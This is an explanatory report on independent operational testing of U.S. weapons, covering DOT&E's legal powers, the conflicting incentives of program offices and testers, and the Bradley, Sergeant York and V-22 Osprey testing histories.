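# Independent Operational Testing and Program-Office Incentives in the Evaluation of Military AI

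## What is operational testing, and why does an independent office oversee it?

Operational testing is the trial of a weapon by ordinary soldiers, sailors or aircrew, under conditions as close to combat as practical, using the version that the military intends to buy. American law requires it before the Pentagon buys a major weapon in quantity. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, defines it as a "field test, under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether the weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. Testing with typical users is important because they may get much less out of a weapon than its designers can. Engineers can usually get a radar they designed to work on a calm day at a test range, but a young operator may have only a few weeks of training, be short of sleep and face an enemy who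 jams the signal.

Since 1983, the law has assigned oversight of these trials to a civilian official, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The director's office (DOT&E) is inside the Department of Defense but outside the chain of officials who develop and buy weapons. It reports its judgements to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress. The department now also calls itself the Department of War, a change that MeriTalk, a trade publication, describes as a rebranding by the Trump administration, but the older name remains in the statutes.

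### From a requirement to full-rate production

Suppose the Army wants an armoured carrier that can move a squad under fire, and expects to buy 2,000 of them. Army staff write a requirement that specifies how fast the carrier must go, what its gun must hit and what its armour must stop. The Army then assigns a program office to develop and buy the carrier, and judges that office on cost, schedule and performance.

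At least on paper, test planning starts early. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Pentagon's instruction on the subject, sets the start alongside the acquisition strategy so that the requirements are measurable. A tester can't measure whether a carrier is "reliable" unless the requirement gives a figure, such as 500 miles between serious breakdowns. A working group then writes a test and evaluation master plan, which matches the data from each trial to the decision it will inform.

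Developmental testing comes next, and the program office is responsible for it. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that the manufacturer may run these tests itself, on prototypes that differ from the final vehicle. One such test might compare the carrier's braking distance with the figure in the contract. The program office pays for the work and uses the results to change the design. A failure at this stage is no cause for alarm, since the tests are meant to find faults while they are still cheap to fix.

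The carrier then enters low-rate initial production, a short early run. According to PolicyRisk, a website that reprints and summarises federal law, the run is meant to supply vehicles for the operational test, establish a production line, and let output rise in an orderly way once testing succeeds. If the run exceeds 10 percent of the planned total, here 200 carriers, the Secretary of Defense must explain why.

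At this point the Army's test agency takes over from the program office, and it plans and runs the operational test. The agency takes carriers from the early production run, gives them to an ordinary infantry company, and sends the company on missions against an opposing force. The Pentagon's rulebook calls for trained operators, normal and extreme conditions, and the full range of threats the vehicle is likely to meet in its lifetime, including cyberattack and electronic jamming.

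Section 4171 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code adds some safeguards. The manufacturer's employees may not help conduct the test, except in roles that the Pentagon plans for them to fill in combat. For example, company mechanics may repair the carrier during the test if the Army plans to take them to war with it. A computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. The program office pays for the test from the carrier's budget but does not run it.

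Separate live-fire tests show what happens when the carrier is hit. Section 4172 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code requires testers to attack a vehicle with munitions that the enemy is likely to use. The vehicle must be "configured for combat", meaning with fuel, ammunition and every other dangerous material aboard. The tests focus mainly on casualties among the people inside. To test a missile, testers fire it at a realistic target and measure its lethality. Congress wrote these rules in 1986, after a dispute over the Army's tests of its Bradley fighting vehicle.

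The service's live-fire organisation conducts the shots, and the program again pays for them. The shots must come early enough for engineers to correct the design before production exceeds a low rate. The Secretary of Defense may waive the full test by certifying to Congress that it would be unreasonably expensive and impractical, but must then explain how the department will judge survivability instead.

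The last step is the full-rate production decision, which for the carrier means deciding whether to build the remaining 1,800 or so. A senior acquisition official, in some programs the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, makes this decision and must wait until Congress has the test office's report. If the official approves, the program office signs the contracts with money that Congress has appropriated.

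### Effective, suitable, survivable

Operational evaluators judge whether a system is effective, suitable and survivable, and a system can meet one of these standards and fail another. A system is effective if the troops who use it can accomplish their mission with it. It is suitable if they can keep it working with the training, spare parts and mechanics they will really have. It is survivable if it withstands attack well enough to protect its users and continue the mission.

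Imagine that the infantry company wins its mock battles. The carriers reach the objective and their guns hit what the crews aim at, so the carrier is effective. But it is not suitable, because over three weeks so many vehicles break down that the company seldom starts a mission with more than half of them, and the mechanics wait days for parts. In the live-fire series, a mine ruptures the fuel tank of a fully loaded vehicle and the fire reaches the troop compartment, so the carrier is not survivable against a common weapon. The same carrier might have met every figure in its contract during developmental testing.

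For example, POGO quotes the test office's finding that the Army's new XM7 rifle, with its electronic sight, had a "low probability of completing one 72-hour wartime mission" without a critical failure. This is evidence about the rifle's suitability, but it doesn't show how well a squad shoots with the rifles that are still working.

The director must also state whether the testing itself was adequate, separately from how well the weapon performed. If the opposing force in the carrier's test had no jammers or modern anti-tank missiles, a run of victories would prove little. Without a separate finding on adequacy, readers could mistake good results from a weak test for evidence of a good weapon.

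### Why Congress created the office

Before 1983 the official in charge of operational testing worked for the official in charge of development. *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons* (Asman, 1983), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, quoted a congressional staffer who compared the Defense Department to students who "not only grade their own exams, but make them up as well". As a result, the paper reported, testers often tried weapons against easy targets with no hostile enemy, and when a weapon did badly, officials often lowered the performance standard until it passed. Managers shortened test schedules to speed up buying and spent test money on cost overruns elsewhere. Congress and the public did not always get an accurate account of the test results.

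Experts had pressed for an independent testing office since a blue-ribbon panel reviewed weapons buying in 1970. On 14 July 1983 the Senate voted 91–5 for an amendment by Senator David Pryor, an Arkansas Democrat, to create one, according to the roll call in Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The margin may overstate support for the idea. In an editorial headed "A Bad Idea for Testing", Aviation Week (1983) attributed the Senate leadership's consent to a compromise, made because the leadership wanted a defence bill before the August recess and needed to protect funding for the MX nuclear missile.

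Critics at the time objected that an independent office would add bureaucracy and lengthen an acquisition process that was already too slow. Asman does not say whether these critics were from the armed services or elsewhere. He replied that the office would delay only weapons that do not work, but this overlooks the time that working weapons also spend waiting for the test and the report.

More recent accounts, including a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), trace the law to the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and to the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, but the gun's decisive trials came after the law passed. The conflict of interest Asman described is the better-documented cause.

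The act became law in September 1983 and took effect that November, according to the legislative history in Counsel Stack's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. The first director did not take office until April 1985, as DOT&E's *Directors, Past and Present* shows. Ten years later, a House committee recommended repealing the office's charter as part of an effort to slim down the Pentagon, but the office survived. Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*, warned the Senate that repeal would bring back "students grading their own exams". Senator William Roth, a Republican, argued that abolishing the office would not remove the need for realistic tests but would leave nobody clearly responsible for approving them (Congressional Record, 1995).

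### The powers in Title 10

The director's powers come from three sections of the law. Section 139 creates the post, and its current text appears in PolicyRisk's *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. Section 4171 governs operational tests of major programs, and section 4172 governs live-fire tests.

| Matter | Section | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | 139 | The President appoints a civilian, for fitness and without regard to party, and the Senate confirms. The President may remove the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. |
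| Reporting line | 139 | The director may take views straight to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval. The director and staff are independent of all acquisition officials. |
| Test plans | 4171 | No operational test of a major program may begin until the director approves the plan and its funding in writing. |
| Test articles | 4171 | The director decides how many units of a major system the program must buy for testing. |
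| Data | 139 | The director may see any record in the department that the director considers necessary, including the data behind simulations, and may send observers to any operational test. |
| Report before full-rate production | 4171 | The director reports whether the tests were adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable. Congress must receive the report before the final decision. |
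| Live fire | 139, 4172 | The director monitors and reviews the tests. The Secretary reports the results to Congress. |
| Annual report | 139 | The director sends it to the Secretary and Congress at the same time, by 31 January. If it is classified or otherwise restricted, Congress must also get an unclassified version. |

Approval of test plans is the strongest of these, because it comes before anyone knows the result. A program office that proposes to test the carrier against an enemy with no artillery can expect the director to refuse approval. The rule on reports is also stricter than it may seem, because Congress must receive the report exactly as the Secretary received it. The Secretary may attach comments but cannot soften the text.

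Other provisions are looser. Until 1993 the statute had the director report directly to the Secretary, without intervening review. Congress removed that sentence and a year later gave the director a slightly weaker right to communicate directly with the Secretary. Section 139 requires the director to send Congress an unclassified annual report but does not require anyone to publish it. The office's independence also depends on the director's post being filled. From January 2025 until Amy Henninger became the tenth appointed director in March 2026, officials whom the Senate had not confirmed for the job ran the office.

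Congress amended section 139 in December 2025, after that year's staff cuts at the office. The Secretary must now request a budget large enough for the director to do the job, and the director may hire federally funded research centres to help with oversight. The amendment also gave the director a new first duty, to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. This duty is in tension with the director's independence from acquisition officials, which remains in the section.

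### The office can report a failure but cannot stop a purchase

Section 4171 requires the director's report before full-rate production can begin, but the report does not have to be favorable. Even if the director writes that the carrier is ineffective, breaks down constantly and burns when it hits a mine, the acquisition official may order the other 1,800 carriers as soon as Congress has the report. POGO cites the F-35 fighter as a program that went into full-rate production although the test office had reported serious deficiencies.

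The director's only real veto is over the test plan. Operational testing cannot begin until the director approves the plan, and a major program may not leave low-rate production until the testing is complete. The director can therefore hold up a program whose managers want a weak test, but cannot use the veto to stop one that has failed a proper test. The veto also doesn't keep weapons out of the field, because the department may put a system into use, or release money to buy it, before the full-rate decision. In that case, the law requires only that the director report as soon as practicable. Henninger lists these "Early Fielding Reports" among the office's regular products in her written answers in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Dr. Amy Henninger*.

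There is a reasonable case for the arrangement, because a flawed carrier may still be better than the one it replaces, and someone who answers for the whole defence budget ought to make that comparison. But a finding then has an effect only if the Secretary or Congress chooses to act on it. Asman wrote in 1983 that Congress "must be willing to cancel" weapons that fail their tests.

### The service test agencies and the middle-tier pathway

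The service test agencies do most of the physical work of testing, and each belongs to a military service. The Army Test and Evaluation Command and the Air Force's operational test centre both appear in a review of test policy by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress. The Army's agency is separate from the program offices, so the carrier's program manager cannot give its testers orders. But it still answers to the leaders of the Army, which asked for the carrier. The test office, one level higher, approves the agency's plan, watches the trial, analyses the results for itself and sends its own report to the Secretary and Congress.

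The independent office reviews testing only for programs on its oversight list. The law requires the director to cover major programs, broadly those above a cost threshold, and allows the director to add others. The list held 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Service test agencies test other systems without that review. The service agency also decides how many units the test needs, unless the system is a major program.

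The carrier's route through development, low-rate production and a full-rate decision is the traditional one. The middle-tier pathway is a faster alternative that skips many of the steps required of major programs. The services use it for rapid prototyping, in which they build and try out a working version of a new idea, and for rapid fielding, in which they buy a design that is close to ready. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the pathway lies outside the test office's formal mandate. The Pentagon's testing rules still apply, and the director can put a middle-tier program on the oversight list, but no statute requires the director to do so. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, according to the Office of Senator Warren, which cites GAO. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether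 the law should explicitly require such oversight.

Congress has since ordered the Secretary to create another alternative to the traditional test sequence, in a provision of the December 2025 defence act that PolicyRisk's *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs* reprints. This alternative test pathway covers programs that the Secretary designates and new programs for software and certain related hardware. These programs need no master plan if the service adopts a unified test strategy and a data strategy, and they are exempt from the initial operational test that section 4171 otherwise requires. For programs under the test office's oversight, the director keeps unrestricted access to the raw test data and must judge whether the program is collecting enough of it, but may not require approval of a test plan before testing begins.

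## Why do program offices and independent testers want different tests?

Program offices and independent testers want different tests because they answer for different mistakes. A program manager is in trouble if the weapon arrives late, costs too much or loses its funding, while a tester is in trouble if it passes and then fails in combat. Suppose the gearbox of the Army's hypothetical carrier overheats on long hills. A tester who suspects this will want a route with long hills. The program manager may agree that the hills are a fair test, but would much rather hold it after engineers have redesigned the gearbox than a month before the production decision.

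### What each party has to lose

The National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998), a study of how the Pentagon could make better use of statistics, describes these incentives for each party. It calls its own description slightly exaggerated, and the description rests more on reasoning about each party's position than on measurement.

Program managers, in this account, are promoted for getting their programs to the next milestone or into full-rate production. This gives them a strong reason to keep to the schedule, and they tend to see defects as problems to fix later. A military manager also usually holds the job for only a few years, while GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) puts the expected time for a major program to deliver an initial capability at more than 12 years. A manager who accepts an easy test will therefore probably have left the job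 by the time troops discover the defects it missed.

The budget process adds to the pressure on program offices. GAO found that the Pentagon's planning process encourages officials to commit funds quickly, before another program can take them, and that the department often measures success by money spent. A bad test result gives other programs an argument for taking the money. The National Research Council panel also noted that a program with serious faults needs more money for development, so it may have the least left for operational testing.

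Managers can have honest reasons to keep quiet about a fault. The carrier's engineers may know that a larger oil cooler will fix the gearbox, but members of Congress cannot check this and may not believe it. Voters will blame members who keep funding a carrier that turns out to be hopeless, so Congress may cut a program that its managers could have saved. A manager who foresees this will be tempted to say nothing until the cooler is installed.

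The service that asked for the weapon has similar interests, since it wants the equipment and has defended the budget for it. In 1983 a Pentagon official proposed a joint program to fire live munitions at the services' own ships, aircraft and vehicles. According to GAO's *Live Fire Testing* (1987), only the Air Force agreed to support it, with conditions. The Marine Corps recommended against it, and the Army and Navy wanted further study. Some of the services' objections were reasonable, because nobody had settled who would pay for the targets.

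Contractors want the production contract, which the test puts at risk. The National Research Council panel conjectured that this risk is useful, and that contractors would leave more problems unresolved without a decision point after the test. But sponsors also compete for approval early, by promising ambitious performance to get a program started, and some of the resulting requirements are impossible to meet or test.

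Congress provides all the money but knows relatively little. The panel ranked the parties by how much information they have and can use, with the public at the bottom, followed by the news media and then legislators, and the contractor and program staff at the top. Legislators also care about jobs in their districts, so a member with a carrier factory at home may want production to continue whatever the test shows.

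An independent tester also has a bias. If the tester approves the carrier and its crews die in it, investigators will ask who passed it. If the tester asks for another month of trials and the carrier reaches the troops late, people will probably blame the program office. The tester therefore has a reason to ask for one more trial even when it would add little. Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, reports that program offices sometimes describe the test office's process as a "black box" and complain of late demands for unplanned tests. Jones writes that some of these demands produced critical insights and others led to a great deal of rework. The incentive alone does not show how much delay testers cause.

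The panel also warned that a tester who comes under the influence of program staff will design a test that partly reflects the staff's view. At present, the test office can order more trials, but the service has to fund them. As a remedy, the panel recommended giving the office's director access to a reserve fund, with the Secretary of Defense approving each use. A program manager who knew the director could pay for extra trials would have more reason to test thoroughly early on.

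### Ways to weaken a test without falsifying data

People can make a test easier without inventing results. Most of the methods below also have innocent uses, so an outsider who sees one in a test plan cannot tell whether anyone meant to hide something.

- The testers can choose easy conditions. They might drive the carrier over dry, flat ground in daylight, perhaps because the nearest range has no hills.
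- They can script the opposing force. If the enemy always attacks from the east at ten o'clock, the crews will be ready. A script also makes trials safer and easier to compare.
- They can run few trials. The size of an operational test depends on the funding that the program manager sets, as the National Research Council panel noted, and a small test may simply miss a fault.
- Officials can relax the requirement. If the carrier breaks down every 300 miles, they can lower the standard from 500 miles to 300 and record a success. Sometimes the original figure was unrealistic and deserved to go.
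- They can exclude failures. In a scoring conference, six to eight people, including testers, evaluators and representatives of the program manager, decide which possible failures count. Excluding a breakdown is fair if a falling tree caused it. But suppose the carrier completes 18 of 22 missions and the conference excludes all four failures. The record now shows 18 successes in 18 attempts.
- They can test late. By then the factory is running and the service owns hundreds of vehicles, so a bad result leads to repairs at most. The National Research Council panel found this a particular problem with software, because officials often assume that programmers can fix it during full-rate production, and software failures are often very serious.
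- They can control what they report. An office might run three tests and publish the best, or put its doubts in a technical annex and leave them out of the summary for Congress.

The director's approval of the test plan is a check on the test conditions, the opposing force and the number of trials. It does much less to address a requirement that the service has already lowered, or a test that comes after most of the money has been spent.

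### How many trials does a buyer need?

Few trials and selective reporting do more damage than most readers would guess, and a short calculation shows how much. Suppose a weapon succeeds in each trial with probability R, and the trials are independent. It will succeed in n trials out of n with probability Rⁿ. A buyer who wants confidence C that the weapon's reliability is at least R should require enough straight successes that a weapon just short of the standard would manage them with probability no greater than 1 − C. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives the zero-failure rule:

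n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The buyer needs 22 straight successes to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence, and 230 to show 99% reliability with the same confidence.

Suppose a missile is required to be 90% reliable but succeeds only 80% of the time. Its chance of getting through the full 22-trial test without a failure, and so passing, is 0.8²², or 0.7%. If the program office can afford only five trials, that chance rises to 0.8⁵, or 33%.

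The office could keep all 22 trials and make them easier. If scripted targets raise the missile's success rate on the range to 97%, it passes 51% of the time, although it is no better in combat. The office could instead run three separate five-trial tests under realistic conditions and report only the best, without falsifying any shot. The missile has a 67% chance of failing any one of these tests and a 0.67³, or 30%, chance of failing all three, so it has a 70% chance of producing at least one perfect score.

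A buyer wants to know how much a pass should change their mind, and Bayes' rule answers this. Suppose the buyer thinks it equally likely that the missile is a good one, with 95% reliability, or a weak one, with 80%. With even odds at the start, the probability that a missile which passed is the good one is:

P(good | pass) = P(pass | good) / [P(pass | good) + P(pass | weak)]

The good missile passes a single five-trial test 77% of the time and the weak one 33% of the time. A buyer who starts out 50% confident that the missile is good should be 0.77 / (0.77 + 0.33), or 70%, confident after it passes. If the office runs three tests and reports only the best, the good missile almost always passes, but the weak one usually does too, so a pass should raise the buyer's confidence only to 59%.

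| What the buyer sees | Weak missile (80%) passes | Good missile (95%) passes | Confidence that a missile which passed is the good one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 straight successes, honest test | 0.7% | 32% | 98% |
| 5 straight successes, honest test | 33% | 77% | 70% |
| 5 straight successes, best of three tests | 70% | 99% | 59% |

The first row of the table also shows why an honest program manager may dread the rigorous test. The good missile comfortably beats the 90% requirement, yet it fails the 22-trial test about two times in three because a single miss means failure. The tester can allow one miss, but must then run 38 trials to keep the same confidence, and the good missile still passes only 43% of the time. A test that reliably accepts good weapons and rejects weak ones needs even more trials.

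Real programs can seldom run such tests. The National Research Council panel imagined a purchase of 1,000 missiles that should come within lethal range of the target 80% of the time. Testers would have to fire about 148 of them to estimate the true rate to within 5 percentage points with 90% confidence. The panel thought critics would be right to object to using up 15% of the arsenal on the test. The problem grows if the missile has to work at night, in rain and against jamming, because each condition then gets only a fraction of the shots.

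A National Research Council panel concluded that statistics from an operational test of reasonable size often cannot, by themselves, support the verdict the law requires. It wanted the Pentagon to stop treating the operational test as a final exam. Testers would instead look for operational faults throughout development and combine the results with data from earlier tests and related systems. A bad result should then be less threatening, because it would come while repairs were still cheap. But much of the additional data would come from contractors, who have a stake in the results, so the panel wanted to keep contractors out of the testing and leave the evaluation to the independent office.

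### The dispute over the Bradley

The Army used several of these methods when it tested the Bradley Fighting Vehicle in the 1980s. The Bradley is an armoured vehicle that carries soldiers into battle alongside tanks. It is armed with a cannon and anti-tank missiles, and it carries a lot of fuel and ammunition. If a warhead gets through the armour, the damage depends largely on what it hits inside.

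The United States had little recent evidence about this. According to GAO's 1987 report, the last comprehensive series of live firings at armoured vehicles had ended in Canada in 1959 and used tanks that did not run and were missing components. The Army's computer models of vulnerability were still based largely on those results. In 1984 the Pentagon began a joint live-fire program to fire Soviet munitions at American equipment loaded for combat. The Army took over the Bradley's tests, paid for them and carried out the first phase in 1985.

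Colonel James Burton, an Air Force officer, monitored the Army's Bradley tests for the Pentagon. Stars and Stripes (1986) reported that Burton told Congress the Army had picked the exact spots to hit and used weapons guided along rails to hit them. He said these tests were fine as far as they went, but that the Army should also have fired at the Bradley under simulated combat conditions.

Where the Army aimed mattered a great deal. It fired ten shots at fully loaded vehicles in this phase, and GAO found that it aimed all ten to avoid the ammunition. The Army fired at the cavalry version, which carries five soldiers, but not the infantry version, which carries nine and so puts more people at risk from each hit.

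The Army answered that it already knew what would happen if a warhead struck the ammunition. An Army spokesman told Stars and Stripes that a Bradley under random fire "will blow up". *Hopeless Hardware*, a Los Angeles Times editorial attacking the tests, quoted an Army general who said there were places on the vehicle where "we could destroy it in one shot". Army testers saw no point in losing an expensive vehicle to confirm this. They preferred to aim where the outcome was uncertain, because those shots would do most to improve the computer models.

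This is a good argument if the purpose of the test is to improve a model, but a poor one if the purpose is to tell Congress how many soldiers are likely to die when an enemy hits a Bradley, because the Army left out the shots that kill the most people. The Pentagon's live-fire office wanted to find the causes of casualties and reduce them, while the Army's ballistics laboratory wanted data for its models. GAO concluded that no technical rule for choosing shots could settle their disagreement about the test's purpose.

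GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1986) largely supported Burton's criticism. GAO found that the first phase of testing did not realistically show the vehicle's vulnerability or likely casualties, and that the Army had set test conditions that made the Bradley look less vulnerable. The Pentagon's monitor had reported that most anti-armour weapons did considerable damage and that the stored ammunition would seriously endanger the crew, but the Army's report contained nothing on the casualties or catastrophic losses to expect when a missile or shell hit the vehicle. These findings do not prove bad faith, and GAO did not conclude that the Army had deliberately slanted its choice of shots.

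The report that went to Congress in December 1985 concluded that the Bradley was less vulnerable than an enemy vehicle, but it left out a problem with the comparison. To put the Bradley's results in context, the Army had fired ten comparable shots at the enemy vehicle, which the unclassified version of GAO's report does not name. The Army could not get the right ammunition to store inside it, so testers used American ammunition that was generally more explosive. This could have made the Bradley look better by comparison. A draft technical report discussed the problem openly, and test officials argued that it could have strongly affected only one of the ten shots. A year after the shots, the technical report was still a rough draft that few decision-makers could see.

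### How to choose where to shoot

The Army began a second phase in March 1986, but a dispute with the Pentagon over shot selection halted it in April. The live-fire office wanted shots that followed the pattern of hits in past wars. As a compromise, the Army offered to take the directions of attack from combat records, draw an ellipse around the apparent centre of the vehicle, and let the test director choose points within it. Gunners learn to aim at the centre, and the Army said 68% of their shots would land inside the ellipse.

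GAO explained why this figure was wrong. In one dimension, about 68% of results fall within one standard deviation of the average. But shots can miss both vertically and horizontally, and an ellipse extending one standard deviation from the centre in each direction contains only 39% of hits. In combat records for a common Soviet rocket-propelled grenade, only 29% of hits fell inside the ellipse, partly because targets move and hide behind hills while the gunner is under fire. The Army's method therefore put too many shots in the middle of the vehicle. This could have favoured the Bradley, because critics were already arguing about changes that moved less vulnerable components towards the middle. Yet the method looked rigorous because it used combat data, training doctrine and a statistical formula.

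A National Research Council board worked out an interim method, which the Army adopted. It selected the direction of attack and the point of impact at random, with some limits to avoid waste. Testers discarded a shot that nearly repeated another. They could skip firing a shot that would obviously destroy the vehicle, but they had to score it as a kill. This met the Army's objection about cost while still counting the worst outcomes. However, all the shots had to pass through the crew compartment, so the test could provide little evidence about hits elsewhere.

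Even the improved plan was small. The board chose 20 shots based on the Pentagon's request, and warned against treating that number as enough for reliable conclusions. The Army planned to compare two versions of the Bradley using twelve matched pairs of shots, which could detect only a very large difference. GAO's *Bradley Vehicle Test Plans* (1987) added that the plan included too few rounds from some likely enemy weapons for statistically significant results, and that the separate operational test left out helicopters and tank-heavy enemy forces.

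### The live-fire law and the changes to the vehicle

Before the second phase was complete, Congress passed the general live-fire rule, now in section 4172, as part of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 1987. The rule's emphasis on casualties follows Burton's position on the main point. It does not specify how testers should choose where to aim, the question that had stopped the Bradley tests.

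The Bradley's history also suggests a reason for requiring tests to finish before production exceeds a low rate. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported that GAO expected the Army to have bought 5,000 of its planned 6,882 Bradleys by the time the live-fire tests ended in 1988. Any fault the tests found would already be in most of the fleet.

A separate section of the act, which covered only the Bradley, required live-fire and operational tests and a comparison between the Army's improved design and a "minimum casualty vehicle" that the Secretary of Defense's office had encouraged. GAO noted that no comparable requirement applied to other fielded equipment, so a service could run a live-fire test on an existing tank and ignore the result.

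The later firings supported only some of the criticisms of the Army. The live-fire office had argued that warheads do more damage when they hit armour at speed than when testers fix them to it and detonate them. The Army compared the two methods with two types of munition and found no consistent difference, but some comparisons had only three shots and the targets were pieces of armour, so the Army could have missed a moderate difference. The Army was also at least partly wrong to be confident that it knew what would happen. GAO reported that firings at fully loaded targets had already produced several "surprises", results that nobody had predicted and that other methods might have missed.

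The tests also led to changes in the vehicle. GAO's late-1987 testimony, *Army's Modifications To Improve the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's Survivability, Reliability, and Performance*, attributed the Army's decision to restow the ammunition inside the Bradley to the test results. The Army planned to put reactive armour, which explodes outwards to disrupt an incoming warhead, on about 600 vehicles at first and eventually on 4,500. According to GAO's *Bradley Vehicle* (1990), the improvements by then included armour against 30-millimetre shells, liners to catch flying debris in the turret, safer storage of fuel and ammunition, and changes to the fire extinguishers. The added protection raised the vehicle's weight to about 65,000 pounds, and the Army fitted a 600-horsepower engine.

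POGO's *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits* credits Burton, saying that the results of his tests were disastrous, forced the Army to revamp the armour and fire protection, and saved American lives. There is good evidence that the tests influenced the design, at least for the ammunition. The claim about lives is plausible but harder to establish, since it depends on how many soldiers would have died in unmodified vehicles.

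Some specialists still doubted that firing at fully loaded vehicles was the best way to learn about them. A National Academies study argued that such tests add little to the vulnerability estimates the Army needs, and that the bigger weakness was the lack of a coordinated program of experiments to supply data for future designs. This argument has some merit, because a burnt-out vehicle may reveal very little about which component failed first. But the mandate for realistic tests seems to have helped the experimenters too. Reed (1992), in *Ballisticians in War and Peace*, a history of the Army's ballistics laboratory, credits live-fire testing with renewing an ageing body of vulnerability data.

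## When have adverse findings stopped or changed a program?

The Army kept the Bradley after its live-fire tests and improved its protection. In other programs, adverse findings were followed by cancellation or years of redesign. Four of these programs are well documented in public sources: an anti-aircraft gun, an aircraft, an uncrewed minehunter and a soldier's headset. A reasonable hypothesis is that officials heed a finding when it comes before large-scale production, is simple to state, becomes public, and has support in Congress or the Office of the Secretary of Defense.

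### The Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun

The Sergeant York (DIVAD) was a pair of 40-millimetre guns aimed by radar and computer. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion to protect forward troops from helicopters and attack aircraft. It wanted the gun quickly, so it scheduled less testing than usual before production. According to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986), the contract with Ford Aerospace let the Army buy three annual batches at fixed prices if it ordered each by a set date, regardless of test results. The good prices put pressure on officials to keep buying, and the Army ordered the first two batches, 146 guns in all.

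Early trials went badly and led to accusations of cheating. Defense Media Network recounts that Representative Denny Smith, an Oregon Republican, accused the Army of faking some results, including in tests where the target drones carried radar reflectors. In September 1984, Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger removed production money from the next year's budget and postponed further buying until he saw results from realistic tests. The tests cost $54 million, according to Time, and Congress would release money for the program only if Weinberger certified that the gun met its contract's performance specifications.

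The Army's six-month developmental test, which ended in May 1985, checked the gun against its contract, and the gun met 141 of the 163 specifications tested. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including some in target detection. The Army also ran an operational test, which ended in June and was the first attempt to see how the gun would perform in a realistic battle. Pilots playing Soviet helicopter crews hovered as far as six kilometres away and, Stars and Stripes reported, demolished the forces the gun was supposed to protect.

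The Army concluded that the Sergeant York gun was significantly better than the weapon it would replace. The gun met 86% of its specifications, but the test office judged it ineffective at air defence, unsuitable for combat because it was out of service too often, and only marginally better than other available weapons.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the Army's Sgt. York gun program on 27 August 1985, accepting the test office's evaluation over the Army's. By then the program was in its fourth year of production, and the Army had received 64 guns. Five days before the decision, senior Army officials had argued against an abrupt stop, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Abrupt Halt to Sgt. York Pact Called Costly* (1986). The Los Angeles Times editorial *Shooting Down a Loser* put the money already spent at $1.8 billion and the saving from cancellation at $3 billion.

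The Army had raised a serious objection to the test, arguing that the six-kilometre threat was largely theoretical because Soviet pilots would seldom hit anything from that distance over Europe's cloudy, rolling country. Pentagon officials overruled it. Their decision mattered because Weinberger cited the gun's failure against distant helicopters as a major reason for cancelling the program. The dispute over range does not explain the finding that the gun was too often out of service.

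The cancellation also has other explanations. Dina Rasor, a prominent opponent of the gun, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that Ford had been "less than vigorous" in lobbying for it. With 22 specifications unmet, Weinberger would have had trouble giving Congress its certificate even if the test office had said nothing. But he had stopped production to wait for the independent operational tests, and he cited them when he announced the decision, so the tests very probably mattered.

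### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward and flies like an aeroplane. The Marine Corps wanted it to replace ageing transport helicopters. The *V-22 Osprey* entry in DOT&E's annual report for 1998 lists a planned fleet of 458 at a total cost of $37 billion, with full-rate production due in early 2000.

Marine and Air Force crews evaluated the aircraft for eight months, ending in July 2000. They flew early production models from ships, airfields and remote sites, according to *MV-22 Operational Evaluation Concludes* (2000), a press release from Boeing, one of the two manufacturers. That April, an Osprey crashed at Marana, Arizona, killing 19 Marines. The accident drew attention to vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own disturbed air and suddenly loses lift.

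The two test organizations then reached different conclusions. The Navy's test agency found the Osprey effective, and suitable for operations from land. Dady reports in *MV-22 Deemed Operationally Effective, Suitable* that the agency withheld judgement on its suitability for ships until it could re-examine the mechanism that folds the rotors and wing. On 8 November the agency recommended the aircraft for the whole fleet. Nine days later the test office reported that the Osprey was effective but not suitable, mainly because it broke down too often, took too much work to maintain and could not communicate well enough with other forces. The Project On Government Oversight noted that an Osprey crossing a large body of water would need an escort aircraft to relay its messages.

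The Navy's testers and the test office agreed on the data but seem to have differed over how much credit to give for repairs. In a briefing on 30 November, published by the Federation of American Scientists (2000), an official said that the Navy's testers had come up with the "exact same numbers" that the test office used. The U.S. Marine Corps said that 118 improvements had helped the aircraft win the Navy's endorsement, whereas the test office had judged the aircraft as tested. The office wanted more trials to check the repairs, to cover requirements the Navy had waived for the evaluation, and to investigate vortex ring state.

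The Osprey had been in low-rate production for about four years by then, but the full-rate decision was still to come. The Marine Corps responded to the test office's report by saying it was confident the aircraft was ready for full-rate production. In December, a second Osprey crashed, again killing people. A blue-ribbon panel reviewed the program, and the Navy restructured it.

The next version had completely redesigned engine housings and more reliable parts. After a second full evaluation, the test office found the Osprey effective, suitable, and survivable against a medium threat. The Pentagon approved full-rate production on 28 September 2005, according to DOT&E's *V-22 Osprey Joint Advanced Vertical Lift Aircraft*. This was more than five years after the date planned in 1998.

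The crashes probably did more than the finding to stop the original schedule. The Marine Corps was still pressing for full-rate production after the adverse report, and the test office itself wrote in a 2005 summary that the Navy restructured the program "following two crashes". No one can know what the acquisition official would have decided without the December crash.

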